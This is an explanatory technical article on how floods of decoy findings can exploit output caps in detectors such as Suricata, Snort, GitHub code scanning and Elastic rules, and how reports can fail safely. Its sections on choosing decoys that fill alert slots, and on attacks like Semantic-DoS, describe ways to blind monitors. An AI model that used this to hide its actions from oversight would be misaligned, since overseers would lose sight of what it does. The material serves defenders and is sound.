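# Output caps in safety detectors: how floods of decoys can hide real findings, and how reports can fail safely

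## What an output cap is and when decoys can exploit it

A detector is a program or model that inspects an input and reports signs of something harmful or sensitive in it. Intrusion detection systems inspect network traffic, code scanners look for security flaws in software, data-loss tools look for card numbers in documents, and guardrail models check what people type into a chatbot. Each item that a detector reports, such as an alert, a detected object or a flagged passage, is called a finding. A finding that marks the start and end of a stretch of text is called a span.

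Many detectors have an output cap, a limit on how many findings, spans or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) go into the report. Ordinary input rarely reaches the cap, so it usually goes unnoticed. But someone can exploit it with decoys, harmless material made to trigger the detector. Producing enough findings to reach a limit is called flooding. A flood can push a serious finding out of the report, delay it, or make it hard to spot among many others.

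The idea is old in network security. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US standards institute NIST, describes a technique called blinding. The attacker sends traffic that sets off many alerts in a short time, often without attacking anything, and runs the real attack alongside it. Either the detection system fails in some way or the alerts for the real attack go unnoticed, and fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

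### From an input to a report

Code scanning on GitHub, a site where many developers store and share software, is a convenient example. When a developer uploads a change, a scanner searches the code for patterns that suggest a flaw. It writes each suspected flaw as one result in a SARIF file, a common format for the output of such tools. GitHub takes in the file, stores the results and displays them as alerts. A developer then reads the alerts and decides what to fix, or a program reads them and acts on its own.

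GitHub's *SARIF results exceed one or more limits* describes limits all along this chain. GitHub accepts a file with up to 25,000 results per run but includes only the top 5,000, ranked by severity. It therefore drops the 1,000 least severe results from a run of 6,000, and it rejects the whole file if a run has 26,000. GitHub calls the 5,000 cap a soft limit, which determines how much it stores and displays, and the 25,000 cap a hard limit, which determines how much it accepts for processing.

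Detectors cap their output partly to save storage and computing time. MITRE's *CWE-779*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that logs can grow until they use up disk space and processor time and slow the whole system. Caps also limit how much people have to read, since a list of 25,000 suspected flaws is of little use to a team that can fix ten a week. Each finding that one stage passes on also adds work for the next.

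There is also a security argument for caps. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that make AI systems slow or expensive to run, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that a cap does not need to tell an attack from an honest input, so an attacker has no classifier to fool. The cap does harm honest inputs that exceed the limit. That harm is small where the number has a sensible ceiling, such as the count of objects in a road scene, and large where it has none. So the risk of hiding findings is not by itself a reason to remove a cap.

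The same survey distinguishes an admission cap, which limits how much material enters a processing stage, from an emission cap (its term for an output cap), which limits how many results leave it. An admission cap protects the stage itself by sparing it the extra work. An output cap protects whatever comes afterwards, and it saves the stage work only if the stage can stop as soon as the report is full. Many implementations can't stop early because they compute the full list before cutting it, as object detectors often do when they merge overlapping boxes (non-maximum suppression). This wastes work, but it helps a defender because a program that has held the full list in memory can count what it cut.

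While a language model is writing, a cap on output tokens also caps work, because each token takes one step of computation. It does not limit the work of reading the prompt.

A limit on input size is different from an output cap, though product documentation tends to list them in the same table. Proofpoint's *DSPM Scanning Limits and Constraints* covers two engines that search stored data for sensitive content. One scans at most 1 MB at a time and the other 16 MB, and both cap total matches at 1,000. Suppose a file holds a customer's passport number. If the number sits beyond the first megabyte, the smaller engine never reads it, so an attacker can hide it with filler alone. If it sits within the first megabyte behind 1,000 fake passport numbers, the engine may well have read it, but the output cap keeps it out of the report. Splitting the file into smaller pieces solves the first problem,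 but it helps with the second only if each piece has its own match limit.

### Displacement, delay and dilution

Displacement occurs when other findings fill a capped report, so the recipient never sees a real finding that the detector made or would otherwise have made.

Displacement need not be permanent. GitHub often advises teams that exceed the soft limit to change nothing, because the number of results per run falls as they fix alerts, until everything fits. When a team scans the same code repeatedly, displacement can therefore become only a delay, provided that somebody fixes or removes the items at the top. Network traffic offers no second scan, because the packet has already passed.

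A flood of decoys can delay a real finding until it is too late to be useful. Gu and colleagues give a simple model of this delay, in which the stages of a system run one after another and one stage normally takes a share f of the total time. If a flood makes that stage take A times as long, the whole system takes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long. For example, if a stage that normally takes a tenth of the running time takes 20 times as long, the whole system takes 2.9 times as long. That slowdown would be unpleasant in a chatbot and could be fatal in a car. Whether it matters depends on the deadline. If the system normally finishes in half the time allowed, the same stage has to take more than 11 times as long before the system misses its deadline.

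Caps and time limits are the usual remedy for delay, but once a limit is reached, the system truncates output, drops items or refuses requests. Gu and colleagues cite AESOP, an attack on chains of several models. The defences tested against it, which included bounded buffers and confidence thresholds, left the operator to choose between a collapse in throughput and discarding 96.7% of the data. A designer who adds a cap to prevent a slowdown therefore accepts the risk that decoys will displace real findings, whether or not that choice is documented.

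Dilution can hide findings without a cap in the software, because the report is complete but too long to read. MITRE's catalogue entry on excessive logging describes this problem. Administrators cannot process the logs effectively, attempted attacks go undetected, and the surplus "can provide cover for an attacker". The entry rates the likelihood of exploitation as low.

Email provides better evidence that people do this deliberately. In subscription bombing, an attacker signs the victim up to thousands of newsletters and websites, which then send genuine confirmation messages. Payer and Wüest (2026), in *Subscription Bombing*, analysed 24 such floods against European companies, which totalled 46,970 unwanted emails, an average of 1,957 per flood. The targeted accounts normally received fewer than ten emails an hour. MITRE's *Email Bombing*, from its catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists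 security alerts among the messages that such a flood can bury, and Microsoft describes the attack as denial of service against the victim's "attention budget".

Sending decoy emails costs an attacker far less than clearing them costs the victim. Payer and Wüest found a service that sends 1,000 emails for as little as $1. They estimate that clearing them takes a person about 113 minutes, or $38 of labour at $20 an hour. In the larger of their two trials, only 929 of 3,930 emails reached the inbox, so a decoy that arrives costs about four times the list price, which is still far less than the cost of clearing it.

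The study does not measure how often the trick succeeds, and nobody can count the purchase confirmations that victims never found. It recounts a 2024 case in which fraudsters bought an iPhone with a victim's card during a flood, but the victim found the confirmation.

An attack that begins as dilution, with too many messages to read, can also become displacement, with real messages kept out. Payer and Wüest note that some mail servers start to reject even legitimate messages beyond a certain volume, until space frees up and the sender tries again.

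### What displacement requires

An attacker can displace a finding only if several conditions hold at once, so a defender can prevent it by breaking any one of them.

Decoys must be easy to make. Typing a fake card number takes almost no effort, but a decoy that requires a stolen account, or a change that a colleague has to approve, takes much more.

Decoys must also count towards the cap, which depends on what the detector treats as a separate finding. If it merges a thousand identical alerts into one line with a counter, they take up only one slot. But a detector can also count the same finding many times. GitHub, for example, limits each repository to 1,000,000 alerts. It explains that a badly configured tool can reach this limit by accident if it puts temporary folder names or changing hashes into its results, because each run appears to produce new alerts. GitHub then blocks all further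 uploads of scan results for that repository until its support staff help to delete the old alerts, which would also benefit an attacker who wanted to hide a real finding.

The selection rule, which determines what the detector keeps when there are too many findings, must also favor the decoys. The detector may keep the first findings, the highest-priority ones, or a random sample. Some detectors don't guarantee which findings they keep. Google Cloud documents a flag in its sensitive-data scanner that, when true, means the item may have more findings than the scanner returned, and that those returned are "an arbitrary subset". Such a flag is an overflow signal, an explicit statement that something is missing.

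Finally, the attack works only if whoever receives the report dismisses the decoys. If a hundred strange alerts lead an analyst to review the whole input by hand, the attacker has drawn attention to what they hoped to hide. An overflow signal has the same effect if somebody acts on it.

The last two conditions pull against each other when the detector ranks by severity. The decoys then have to look serious to the machine and trivial to the person. That is a narrower target than it first appears, but it is not an empty one: it describes every high-severity false alarm that a team has learned to ignore. (The decline in people's response after many unimportant alerts is known as alert fatigue.)

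### Rules that block on any finding

Some systems only need to know whether the detector found anything. For example, a filter might refuse any message with at least one finding. If the detector catches something harmful in a message, even a cap of 1 leaves a finding in the report, so the filter blocks the message however many decoys it contains.

This holds only if any finding at all is enough to trigger the decision. If a filter blocks only on severe findings and looks for them in a capped list, mild findings can displace the severe ones. The fix is to decide whether to block before truncating the list. Suricata, an open-source program that monitors network traffic, works this way when it sits in the path of the traffic and can block it. According to its documentation, if a drop rule matches, Suricata still drops the packet when the alert queue overflows, though the alert may be missing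 from the record. A threshold set too high for the cap also fails. A filter that blocks only above 100 findings will never block anything if its detector reports at most 100.

The argument also assumes that the detector finishes. If a flood of decoys makes it time out, the outcome depends on whether the system fails open, letting the input through, or fails closed, blocking it.

Programs that act on each finding separately are much more exposed to decoys than programs that simply block content. A redaction tool blacks out only the passages on its list, so any passage omitted because of a cap stays legible. Google Cloud's image redaction service prevents this by returning an error if a request includes a limit on findings, because a limit could mean that "only some data is redacted".

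Blocking on any finding has its own weakness, because anyone who can slip a decoy into other people's material can get that material blocked. Gu and colleagues describe Semantic-DoS, an attack that plays phrases of one to five tokens that sound like safety warnings into a robot's audio channel. The phrases brought the robot to a hard stop in up to 98.3% of attempts. The attack didn't have to defeat the robot's safety training, because that training called for stopping. The same survey observes more generally that a safety fallback can become a target. An email filter that quarantines everything suspicious hides nothing from the security team, but a competitor could use it to delay the invoices.

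### A model with K slots

A small model shows how much the selection rule matters. Suppose a detector produces N findings on some input, but its report has only K slots, where K is less than N. Assume first that one finding is real and the rest are decoys.

Under first come, first kept, the real finding survives if fewer than K findings arrive before it. With K = 100, an attacker removes it by placing 100 decoys ahead of it, but 99 are not enough. Decoys that arrive later have no effect, however many there are. The rule therefore protects the finding only if the attacker cannot control the order.

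Under ranking, the real finding survives if fewer than K findings outrank it. Arrival order doesn't matter when scores differ, and a million mild decoys cannot displace one severe finding, though a hundred higher-scoring ones can. Many detectors have only a handful of severity levels, so a decoy may easily tie with the real finding. If the detector breaks ties by arrival order, decoys that arrive earlier can still push the real finding out, as they can under a first-come cap.

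Under uniform random selection, each finding has the same chance of getting a slot, so the real one survives with probability K/N. With K = 100 and N = 1,000, that is 10%. The attacker can never be certain of hiding the real finding, and each further reduction in its chance of survival takes more decoys. Cutting that chance to 1% takes 10,000 findings in total, whereas 100 decoys were enough to hide the real finding under first-come selection.

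Real attacks often leave more than one trace, and the recipient may need to see only one of them. Suppose m of the N findings are real. Write C(N, K) for the number of ways to choose K findings out of N. The number of ways to choose K findings with no real one among them is C(N − m, K), because all K must then come from the N − m decoys. All choices are equally likely, so the chance that at least one real finding survives is

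1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K).

For m = 1, this reduces to K/N. With fewer than K decoys, C(N − m, K) is zero, so at least one real finding is certain to survive. For K = 100 and N = 1,000 with five real findings, the second term is (900 × 899 × 898 × 897 × 896) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996), or about 0.59, so the chance that at least one survives is about 41%.

| Findings in all (N), with K = 100 | One real finding survives | At least one of five survives |
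|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 4.9% |

Seeing one of the five real findings is enough to start an investigation, but a redaction tool needs all five. With N = 1,000, the chance of seeing all five is roughly one in 110,000.

Repeating a scan helps if each run makes a new random selection of which findings to keep. If each run has a 10% chance of keeping the one real finding, ten independent runs on the same input will show it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the runs reuse the same random seed, they all produce the same report, and the chance stays at 10%.

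These figures don't apply to a detector that chooses findings arbitrarily rather than randomly. An arbitrary subset might be whatever the server finished first. An attacker could learn to predict that, and the rule would then work like first come, first served. Random choice also has a drawback when there is no attacker. If a badly written program sets off 1,000 genuine alerts, a random sample of 100 omits the worst one nine times out of ten, while a ranked list would put it at the top.

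The formula also applies to dilution, with K as the number of messages the reader opens. The average flood in Payer and Wüest's sample had 1,957 decoys. If one real warning is hidden among them, a reader who opens 100 messages at random has about a 5% chance of opening it. The true figure is probably higher, because people do not open mail at random and a subject line from their own bank stands out among newsletters in Polish. It would be lower if the decoys looked like messages from the bank.

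## Suricata: fifteen alerts per network packet

Data crosses a network in small units called packets, and Suricata compares each packet with a list of rules, often thousands long. A rule describes a pattern, such as a certain string in a web request, and the protocol, addresses and ports it applies to. It also sets what Suricata does when the pattern matches. An alert rule only reports the packet. A drop rule blocks and reports it, a reject rule also sends an error to both ends, and a pass rule ends the inspection of that packet. Drop and reject rules can block traffic only if it passes through Suricata.

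A single packet can match several rules. A web request, for example, might match one rule about an outdated browser, another about a suspicious address and a third about an actual exploit. Suricata's packet-alert-max setting limits it to 15 alerts per packet by default. In the slot model K is therefore 15, and every packet starts with an empty report. Decoys in other packets take up none of these slots, though they may exhaust whoever reads the alerts. To displace a real alert, decoys have to match rules on the same packet as the attack. That leaves little room for them, because the default packet size in Suricata's configuration guide is 1,514 bytes.

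### From a match to an alert

Suricata's *detect-engine-alert.c*, the source file that handles alerts, shows what happens when many rules match. Suricata first adds every match to a working queue, which doubles in size whenever it fills up. Once it has compared the packet with all the relevant rules, it sorts the queue by the rank of the rules. It then goes down the sorted list and does three things with each match:

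1. It checks the operator's thresholds and suppression settings, which can silence the alert and sometimes cancel the rule's action too.
2. It applies the rule's action, such as drop, to the packet and in some cases to the rest of the connection.
3. It copies the alert into the packet's final list if that list has a free slot. If not, it discards the alert and adds one to a counter.

According to the configuration guide, when the queue is full, an alert from a higher-priority rule replaces one from a lower-priority rule, and Suricata discards any new alert that ranks too low. In *userguide*, the note that accompanied this part of the guide, Fajardini Reichow admits that the code doesn't really replace anything, but says the difference shouldn't matter to users. It doesn't matter, because Suricata keeps the 15 highest-ranked alerts either way.

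The guide illustrates the counters with eight alerts. The statistics log shows 3 under detect.alert, 4 under detect.alert_queue_overflow and 1 under detect.alerts_suppressed. Suricata kept three alerts, discarded four because the queue was full, and suppressed one because its rule had the keyword noalert. (With this keyword, Suricata carries out a rule's action but doesn't report the match.)

These numbers cannot come from the default setting, because a packet overflows the default limit only after keeping 15 alerts. The limit in the example must have been three or lower. If it was three, a single packet could account for all eight alerts. If it was one, the three surviving alerts came from three different packets. The log would look the same in both cases, so a reader can tell how many alerts Suricata lost but not which packets or rules produced them.

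### How silent rules used up the slots

The limit of 15 was once fixed in the source code. In *Use configurable or more dynamic @ PACKET_ALERT_MAX@*, a ticket in the project's issue tracker, Antoine asked for the limit to be made configurable after hitting it while writing a test. The test used HTTP/2, a version of the web protocol that can carry several requests in one packet. One packet held three requests and many variants of a rule matched it, so the limit can be reached without an attacker.

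Versions 5.0.8 and 6.0.4 had a worse problem with rules that use noalert, a keyword that stops a rule from generating an alert. Many rules use it because they only set up conditions that other rules check. Suricata's *Alert Keywords* gives the example of a rule that recognises a browser and sets a marker on the connection, called a flowbit, which other rules can check. In another ticket, *alerts*, Julien reported that the two versions stored noalert matches in the same 15 slots as all other matches and removed them only at the end. An installation with many such rules could easily reach the limit.

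Suppose Suricata had already stored 12 noalert matches for a packet when five rules that should raise an alert also matched. Only three of the five alerts would fit. Suricata would then remove the 12 noalert matches and report three alerts. Three is well below the limit of 15, so even an analyst who knew about the limit would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Unlike the decoys in an ordinary flood, the noalert matches took up slots without appearing in the report.

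The developers had introduced this behavior to solve a different problem. Julien, in *rules*, described drop rules with noalert that blocked only the first packet in each direction of a connection and let the rest through. The keyword was supposed to silence the report, but it also prevented Suricata from applying the drop to the whole connection. Storing the silent matches until the end solved this, but they then took up slots that other matches could have used. Both bugs arose because Suricata did not separate deciding what to do with a packet from deciding what to report about it.

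In a follow-up ticket, Julien proposed a separate working queue for candidates, so that only the final alerts would go into the packet's own list. Fajardini Reichow then rewrote the code to process the whole queue before copying anything. Version 6.0.6, which Suricata (2022) released on 12 July, included the new queue, the noalert fix and a configurable limit.

The same release added the overflow counter. In *log out to stats alerts that have been discarded from packet queue*, Fajardini Reichow had asked for the statistics to include discarded alerts. Fajardini Reichow explains in another ticket that the first version of the counter could crash Suricata when the working queue failed to grow and the program tried to count the discarded alert. The developers fixed this before the release.

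Developers found by testing and reading code that alerts could disappear. None of these tickets mentions a real attack that anyone missed.

The new working queue had no upper limit, and this later became a security flaw. Suricata stores the size of the queue in a 16-bit number, which can't go above 65,535. Twelve doublings take the queue from 15 places to 61,440, and a thirteenth would exceed that maximum. The program could then keep using memory it had already released. OSV's *CVE-2026-22264* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the severity at 7.4 out of 10. The workaround in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22264 suricata* (2026) is to avoid untrusted rule sets or to run fewer than 65,536 rules that can match the same packet, so most installations probably never came close to triggering the flaw. Bhardwaj, in *detect/alert*, fixed it by capping the working queue, at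 a much higher limit than the original cap.

### Blocking does not depend on a free slot

Suricata applies a rule's action before it looks for a free alert slot, so a drop rule still blocks the packet when its alert is discarded. It also continues down the list after the slots are full, so even a drop rule in 40th place takes effect. Suricata's *Firewall Mode Stats* documents the same behavior for a newer mode in which Suricata acts as a firewall. That mode has a separate counter for discarded alerts.

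Suricata also stores the reason for a block separately. When a drop rule matches, Suricata records the first such rule on the packet before adding the match to the working queue, "so we save it even if appending fails", according to a comment in the source code.

Drop rules should rarely lose their alerts. In the default order they rank above reject and alert rules, so only other drop rules can fill the 15 slots ahead of them. If they did, the report would show 15 alerts from drop rules on a single packet, which would be hard to mistake for normal traffic.

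This protection can fail if the working queue cannot grow, because memory has run out or the queue has reached its maximum size. Suricata then discards further matches before it applies actions, so a drop rule among them may not take effect. This would require an extraordinary packet or a badly overloaded machine.

A more ordinary problem occurs when something other than Suricata does the blocking. Some operators might have a script that reads the alert log and adds the offending addresses to a firewall. If other alerts have displaced the relevant one from the log, the script blocks nothing, and the separation inside Suricata doesn't help. An installation that only monitors a copy of the traffic has the same problem, because alerts are its only output.

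Separating blocking from reporting also means that traffic can disappear without an explanation. A user describes this in the forum thread *Suricata inline drops traffic but alerts are not always generated*, although the alert limit is only one of several possible causes. Unexplained drops are annoying to debug, but much better than letting an attack through because a list was full.

### Which decoys can still displace an alert

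Ranking protects an alert only if the ranking reflects what matters. The guide says that higher-priority rules win, but the priority assigned by a rule's author is the last of the eight criteria listed in Suricata's *Rule Processing*. The rule's action comes first, and the next six criteria concern whether the rule uses flowbits or similar markers and variables. The assigned priority only decides between rules that are equal on the other seven criteria, so a rule with priority 1, the most urgent level, can rank below a rule that sets a marker on the connection.

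This order makes sense for evaluating rules, since a rule that sets a marker should generally run before one that checks it, but it makes much less sense for deciding what an analyst needs to see. It isn't ideal for evaluation either. In the open ticket *detect*, Bhardwaj points out that a pass rule can come before the alert rule whose marker it depends on, because the order gives more weight to a rule's action than to its marker. Bhardwaj was unsure whether the developers should change the order or just document it.

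Decoys that rank below the real alert can't hide it, however many there are. Matches on drop rules rank high, but where Suricata can block, they stop the packet and the attack inside it. The attacker therefore needs 15 matches on one packet from alert rules that outrank the real one, either because they use markers and still report their matches or because they have a more urgent priority. Suricata's documentation calls this a corner case, which seems right for a typical packet.

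Exceeding the 15-alert limit is less unusual than it may seem, because Suricata doesn't merge repeated matches of the same rule. If one rule matches each of three requests in an HTTP/2 packet, it takes up three of the 15 slots.

In Saldanha's rule-sorting code, *detect-engine-sigorder.c*, when two rules tie on all eight criteria, the one with the lower ID number ranks higher. Unlike arrival order, a rule's ID number is outside the sender's control. However, the number is unrelated to how serious a match is, and when two tied rules compete for the last slot, the same one always loses. Anyone with a copy of the rule set can work out which one.

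Several matches of the same rule share one ID, so Suricata ranks them by request, newest first. An overflow among them does less harm because the analyst still learns that the rule matched, but may not learn about every request that triggered it.

Pass rules are a bigger concern than ties. When a pass rule matches, Suricata stops processing the packet, and any alerts that would have followed are not included in the overflow count. This is intended, but an overly broad pass rule can hide more alerts than the limit does.

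### Snort and Cisco: events stored and events logged

Snort, an older open-source detector now owned by Cisco, has two limits where Suricata has one. By default, it stores up to 8 events per packet and logs 3 of them, according to Daniel Roelker's documentation. Cisco's *Per packet intrusion event generation limits* describes the same two settings for the company's commercial products, where the number logged cannot exceed the number stored.

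With Snort's defaults, three higher-ranked decoys are enough to keep an event out of the log, compared with 15 in Suricata. Norton (2004) explained in *max_queue_events*, a message to the Snort mailing list, that Snort versions before 2.1.3 could log only one event per packet, so one higher-ranked decoy was enough.

Snort and Cisco both let the operator rank events either by priority or by the length of the text that the rule matched, with the longest first. Snort ranks by length by default. Ranking by priority is closer to ranking by severity than Suricata's order is. A long exact match is less likely to be a coincidence than a short one, so ranking by length favors specific rules over vague ones, but a long match isn't necessarily serious. Someone who can write freely into a packet may also find it easier to trigger a rule with a long pattern than a rule with a high priority, so priority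 is probably the better choice for operators who worry more about decoys than about false alarms.

Ranking by length also means that events from rules always come before events from the decoders and preprocessors, which parse traffic before the rules are applied. If a packet is malformed in a suspicious way and also matches three rules, the default setting logs the three rule matches but not the malformation.

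The storage limit also matters, because ranking only helps events that are in the queue. If the queue is full at eight events, Snort drops the ninth because it arrived too late, however high it would have ranked, and raising the number of logged events won't recover it.

Snort also separates blocking from reporting. Norton told users that the queue setting had "nothing to do with dropping traffic, at least not directly". According to the version 3 manual (Snort, 2021), action plugins run before thresholding, the step that limits repeated alerts over time, and logging plugins run after it.

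Each additional limit is another place where events can be lost. In *Issues in changing max_queue_events value*, a post to the Snort mailing list, Uniyal (2017) reported a test in which 200 rules should have raised alerts but only 100 did. Raising the queue setting to 300 made no difference. The limits section of Snort's output showed 100 under "Match" and zero under "Queue" and "Log". Most likely, a limit on matches had removed the other 100 events before they reached the queue. An operator who checked only the queue counter would have concluded that nothing was missing.

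### Who reads the overflow counter

Suricata's counter signals overflow more precisely than the yes-or-no flag in Google Cloud's scanner. But the counter appears in the statistics, next to memory figures and packet counts, so an analyst reading the 15 remaining alerts can't tell from them that there was a 16th.

By default, Suricata writes its statistics every eight seconds. On a network that carries 100,000 packets a second, an increase in the counter therefore narrows the loss down only to a group of 800,000 packets. That is enough for tuning the system, which is the purpose of the guide's advice to leave the limit at 15 unless the number of discarded alerts is high. For someone investigating an attack, a high number is the wrong test, because a single discarded alert may be the one that mattered. Overflows should be rare, so a team can reasonably set its monitoring to notify someone whenever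 the counter rises, then raise the limit if legitimate traffic turns out to be the cause.

Snort's counts are even easier to miss. Unless the operator has set up a separate module to record them while Snort runs, it prints them only when it shuts down, which on a production system may be months after the event.

A recording of the traffic lets an analyst recover lost alerts, which a counter cannot do. Suricata can save packets to a file, and one of its settings saves only connections that have raised an alert. This includes any connection with a packet that filled the alert queue. An analyst can later run Suricata on the file with a higher limit and see the alerts that did not fit the first time. Without a recording, the traffic could not be scanned again. The recording leaves out encrypted streams after the key exchange and the later part of very long connections.

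The developers know that the counter is easy to overlook. In the open ticket *detect/alert*, Fajardini Reichow suggests that Suricata also log an event when it discards a lower-priority alert. This event could identify the packet and appear where analysts already look. It would need its own slot, though, like the one Suricata reserves for the first drop rule. If it had to compete for one of the 15, the flood it was meant to report could push it out too.

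## Alert limits over time: throttling and Elastic's cap per rule run

Suricata's alert limit resets with every packet, so decoys must be in the same packet as the attack to hide it. Other systems limit how many alerts they produce or send in a given period. Decoys that count towards the same limit as the attack can then use it up before the attack begins, whichever packets they arrive in.

### Alert floods in the early 2000s

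In March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, a program that was not yet public. According to Tedesco and Aickelin's *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2005), Stick and a similar tool called Snot read the published rules for the intrusion detector Snort and generated traffic to match them, so Snort reported attacks that had never taken place. The packets could also carry random source addresses, which made the flood hard to stop with a simple firewall rule.

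According to Tedesco and Aickelin, such a flood can bury real alerts among false ones, fill the sensor's disk, or produce alerts faster than the sensor can pass them on, so that it loses some or stops working. Developers had little reason to make alerting fast, because alerts are supposed to be rare. For example, Snort's preferred output format emptied its buffer more often than necessary, which added work for every alert.

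Snort's developers responded in version 1.8 with stream4, a component that tracks TCP connections. Two computers open such a connection by exchanging a few short messages before they send any data. Stream4 made Snort ignore packets that only looked like part of a connection. To raise an alert, an attacker then had to send at least three packets and needed a computer on the monitored network that would answer, which a firewall might prevent. This made decoys harder to produce, but it didn't help with protocols that have no connections or attacks that fit into a single packet.

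Operators could also narrow their rules. For example, a rule for attacks on BIND, a DNS server program, could raise an alert only when the packet is addressed to a known DNS server. Decoys sent to any other machine would then raise no alerts. But the operator would also no longer learn that somebody had tried the same attack on a web server.

### The token bucket

A token bucket is a common way to limit a rate, such as bandwidth use on a network or how fast someone can send chat messages. The bucket holds up to b tokens and gains r new ones per second. Each alert uses up one token to pass, and the filter discards any alert that arrives when the bucket is empty. Tokens accumulate in quiet periods, so a short burst of alerts can get through.

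At most b + rt alerts can pass in t seconds, because the bucket starts with no more than b tokens and gains no more than rt. With b = 20 and r = 1, at most 80 alerts can pass in a minute, however many arrive.

This protects the reader, but it does little to get a real alert through a flood. If decoys arrive at a rate L above r, they empty a full bucket in b/(L − r) seconds, which is a tenth of a second at L = 200 per second. After that, only about r of every L alerts pass, so a real alert at a random place in the stream has about a 0.5% chance of passing. An attack that raises 100 alerts spread over the flood is more likely to be noticed, because the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

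As with any first-come rule, the chance can be lower if the attacker controls the timing.

Changing the bucket size or refill rate doesn't solve the problem. A bucket of 10,000 tokens would last 50 seconds instead of a tenth of a second. To give the real alert an even chance, r would have to be 100 per second, and nobody can read that many alerts. Using several buckets, such as one per rule, helps more because decoys that match one rule then take no tokens from another rule's bucket. But n buckets can together pass n(b + rt) alerts, so a flood spread over many rules still reaches the analyst.

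### A bucket for each step of an attack

Tedesco and Aickelin proposed using an attack graph to decide which alerts should share a bucket. An attack graph maps the ways an intruder could move through a particular network. Some nodes represent exploits, each defined by a vulnerability, the machine the attack comes from and the machine it targets. Other nodes represent conditions, such as control over the web server. Arrows show which conditions an exploit requires and which it creates. Software draws the graph from a vulnerability scan, the detection rules and a database of known flaws.

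Suppose the graph shows that an intruder who controls the web server can attack the database behind it. An alert about the database is then more worrying if it follows one about the web server. Many programs that look for such sequences search only a sliding window of recent alerts, and a flood can push the first step out of the window before the second one happens. The method by Wang and colleagues, which Tedesco and Aickelin built on, instead keeps the latest alert for each exploit node, however old it is. Decoys can replace an alert only with another alert for the same node, so the step stays on record.

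Tedesco and Aickelin added a token bucket to every exploit node. When a node's bucket is empty, the program discards further alerts for that node but counts them, and reports the count when a token becomes available. (Unix system logs do something similar with the line "last message repeated N times".) Alerts that match no node go through a separate bucket for each rule.

The design works because a second alert for the same node adds nothing to the sequence, so the analyst can still see that somebody attacked the web server and then the database. But the counter does not distinguish between alerts in the same bucket. If decoys and a real attack match the same node, the log may keep the time and contents of a decoy packet, while the real attack only adds one to the count.

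They tested the idea with Tedesco's own detector, Firestorm, on a recording of a flood from a hacking contest at the Defcon conference. The flood sent about 7,343 packets per second of ICMP, the protocol behind the ping command. The detector had about 1,600 rules, and each bucket allowed two alerts per second with a burst of 20. They ran the test twice, using the attack graph both times but the buckets only in the second run.

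| Average of three runs | Without buckets | With buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 300,741 | 696 |
| Data logged | 475,229 KB | 1,092 KB |
| Processor time | 13.1 s | 12.2 s |
| Running time | 18.5 s | 12.8 s |

This is a large reduction, but Tedesco and Aickelin measured only volume and speed. They didn't check whether the alerts for a real attack survived the flood, even though the graph was meant to preserve them. The flood was also easy for buckets to limit because it repeated the same kind of packet. A tool like Snot, which can draw on the whole rule set, would be harder to contain. If each of the 1,600 rules had its own bucket with these settings, up to 224,000 alerts could pass in the first minute.

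The method also needs a complete graph. If the vulnerability scan missed a machine, alerts about that machine go into the buckets for individual rules, where a real alert competes with every decoy that matches the same rule. Tedesco and Aickelin called their settings rather arbitrary and left the handling of these alerts to further research.

### Elastic Security: 100 alerts per rule run

Companies use Elastic Security to search their logs for signs of an attack. Servers, laptops and network devices send records of events to a database, and detection rules search it on a schedule, for example every five minutes. The simplest rules, custom queries, create one alert for every matching event, as an Elastic engineer explained in frank_rib's forum thread *Single behavior generates several alerts*.

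Each rule can create up to 100 alerts per run by default, according to Elastic's *Common rule settings*. The number dates back at least to a source code change by dhurley14 (2019). A colleague who reviewed the change liked that every rule would have a maximum, because users would have to raise it deliberately.

Users can raise the alert limit for a single rule, but a system-wide ceiling takes precedence. Elastic's prebuilt rule for alerts from its own endpoint protection software used to have a limit of 10,000 alerts per run. In the setup notes, Elastic warned that the rule would still create at most 1,000 if the ceiling was 1,000, and that serverless customers couldn't change the ceiling. *Update Max signals value to supported limits* (shashank-elastic, 2025) later lowered the limit to 1,000 for all such rules, because Elastic's cloud service had not allowed more since version 8.5.

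Elastic has good reasons to limit alerts. Rules can perform an action for each alert, such as sending an email, and too many actions can clog the queue of background tasks. Elastic's *Alerting production considerations* gives the example of a rule that generates 100,000 alerts in one run and so schedules 100,000 emails. Elastic also limits the number of actions separately, so an alert can exist without anyone receiving the email about it. If the alert limit is very high, a run can produce more alert data than the database can process at once, which makes the rule fail with an error, as Elastic's *Troubleshoot detection rules* explains.

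Each rule has its own cap, so a flood of failed logins takes no slots from a rule that looks for ransomware. To hide a real attack, decoys have to match the same rule in the same run. A slow rate is enough, since one decoy every three seconds produces 100 in five minutes. A badly written rule at a busy company could match that many events without any attacker.

### Whether leftover events wait for the next run

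Suppose 6,000 decoys match a rule at about the same time, followed by one real attack. If the rule doesn't carry leftover events over to later runs, it never raises an alert for the attack. Even if it did carry them over, taking the oldest first, it would need 60 runs to work through the decoys. At one run every five minutes, the alert for the real attack would arrive five hours late.

Elastic's documentation is inconsistent about whether a rule that reaches its limit processes the remaining events later. *How alerts are generated*, a page from a preview site for the documentation, has the clearest statement. It says the rule "processes remaining events on subsequent executions" and makes no exception for any type of rule. The published troubleshooting page quotes a warning that "Some alerts were not created" and doesn't suggest that they will be created later.

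Most of the discrepancy comes from how a rule chooses which events to search. Each run covers the interval since the last run plus some extra time, called the look-back, to catch events if a run starts late. With a five-minute interval and a one-minute look-back, every run searches the last six minutes. According to the preview page, the engine searches further back if it missed earlier runs. That wouldn't help after a run that reached its limit, because that run wasn't missed.

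A leftover event can therefore still become an alert only if it is inside the next run's window. Say a rule runs at 12:05 and 12:10. The first run covers 11:59 to 12:05 and the second covers 12:04 to 12:10. If 500 matching events occur at 12:02, the first run creates 100 alerts, and the other 400 events never become alerts because the second run doesn't cover them. If the 500 events occur at 12:04:30 instead, both runs cover them. Elastic checks which events already have an alert, so the second run can create another 100 if the duplicates don't count towards its limit, which still leaves 300 events without an alert.

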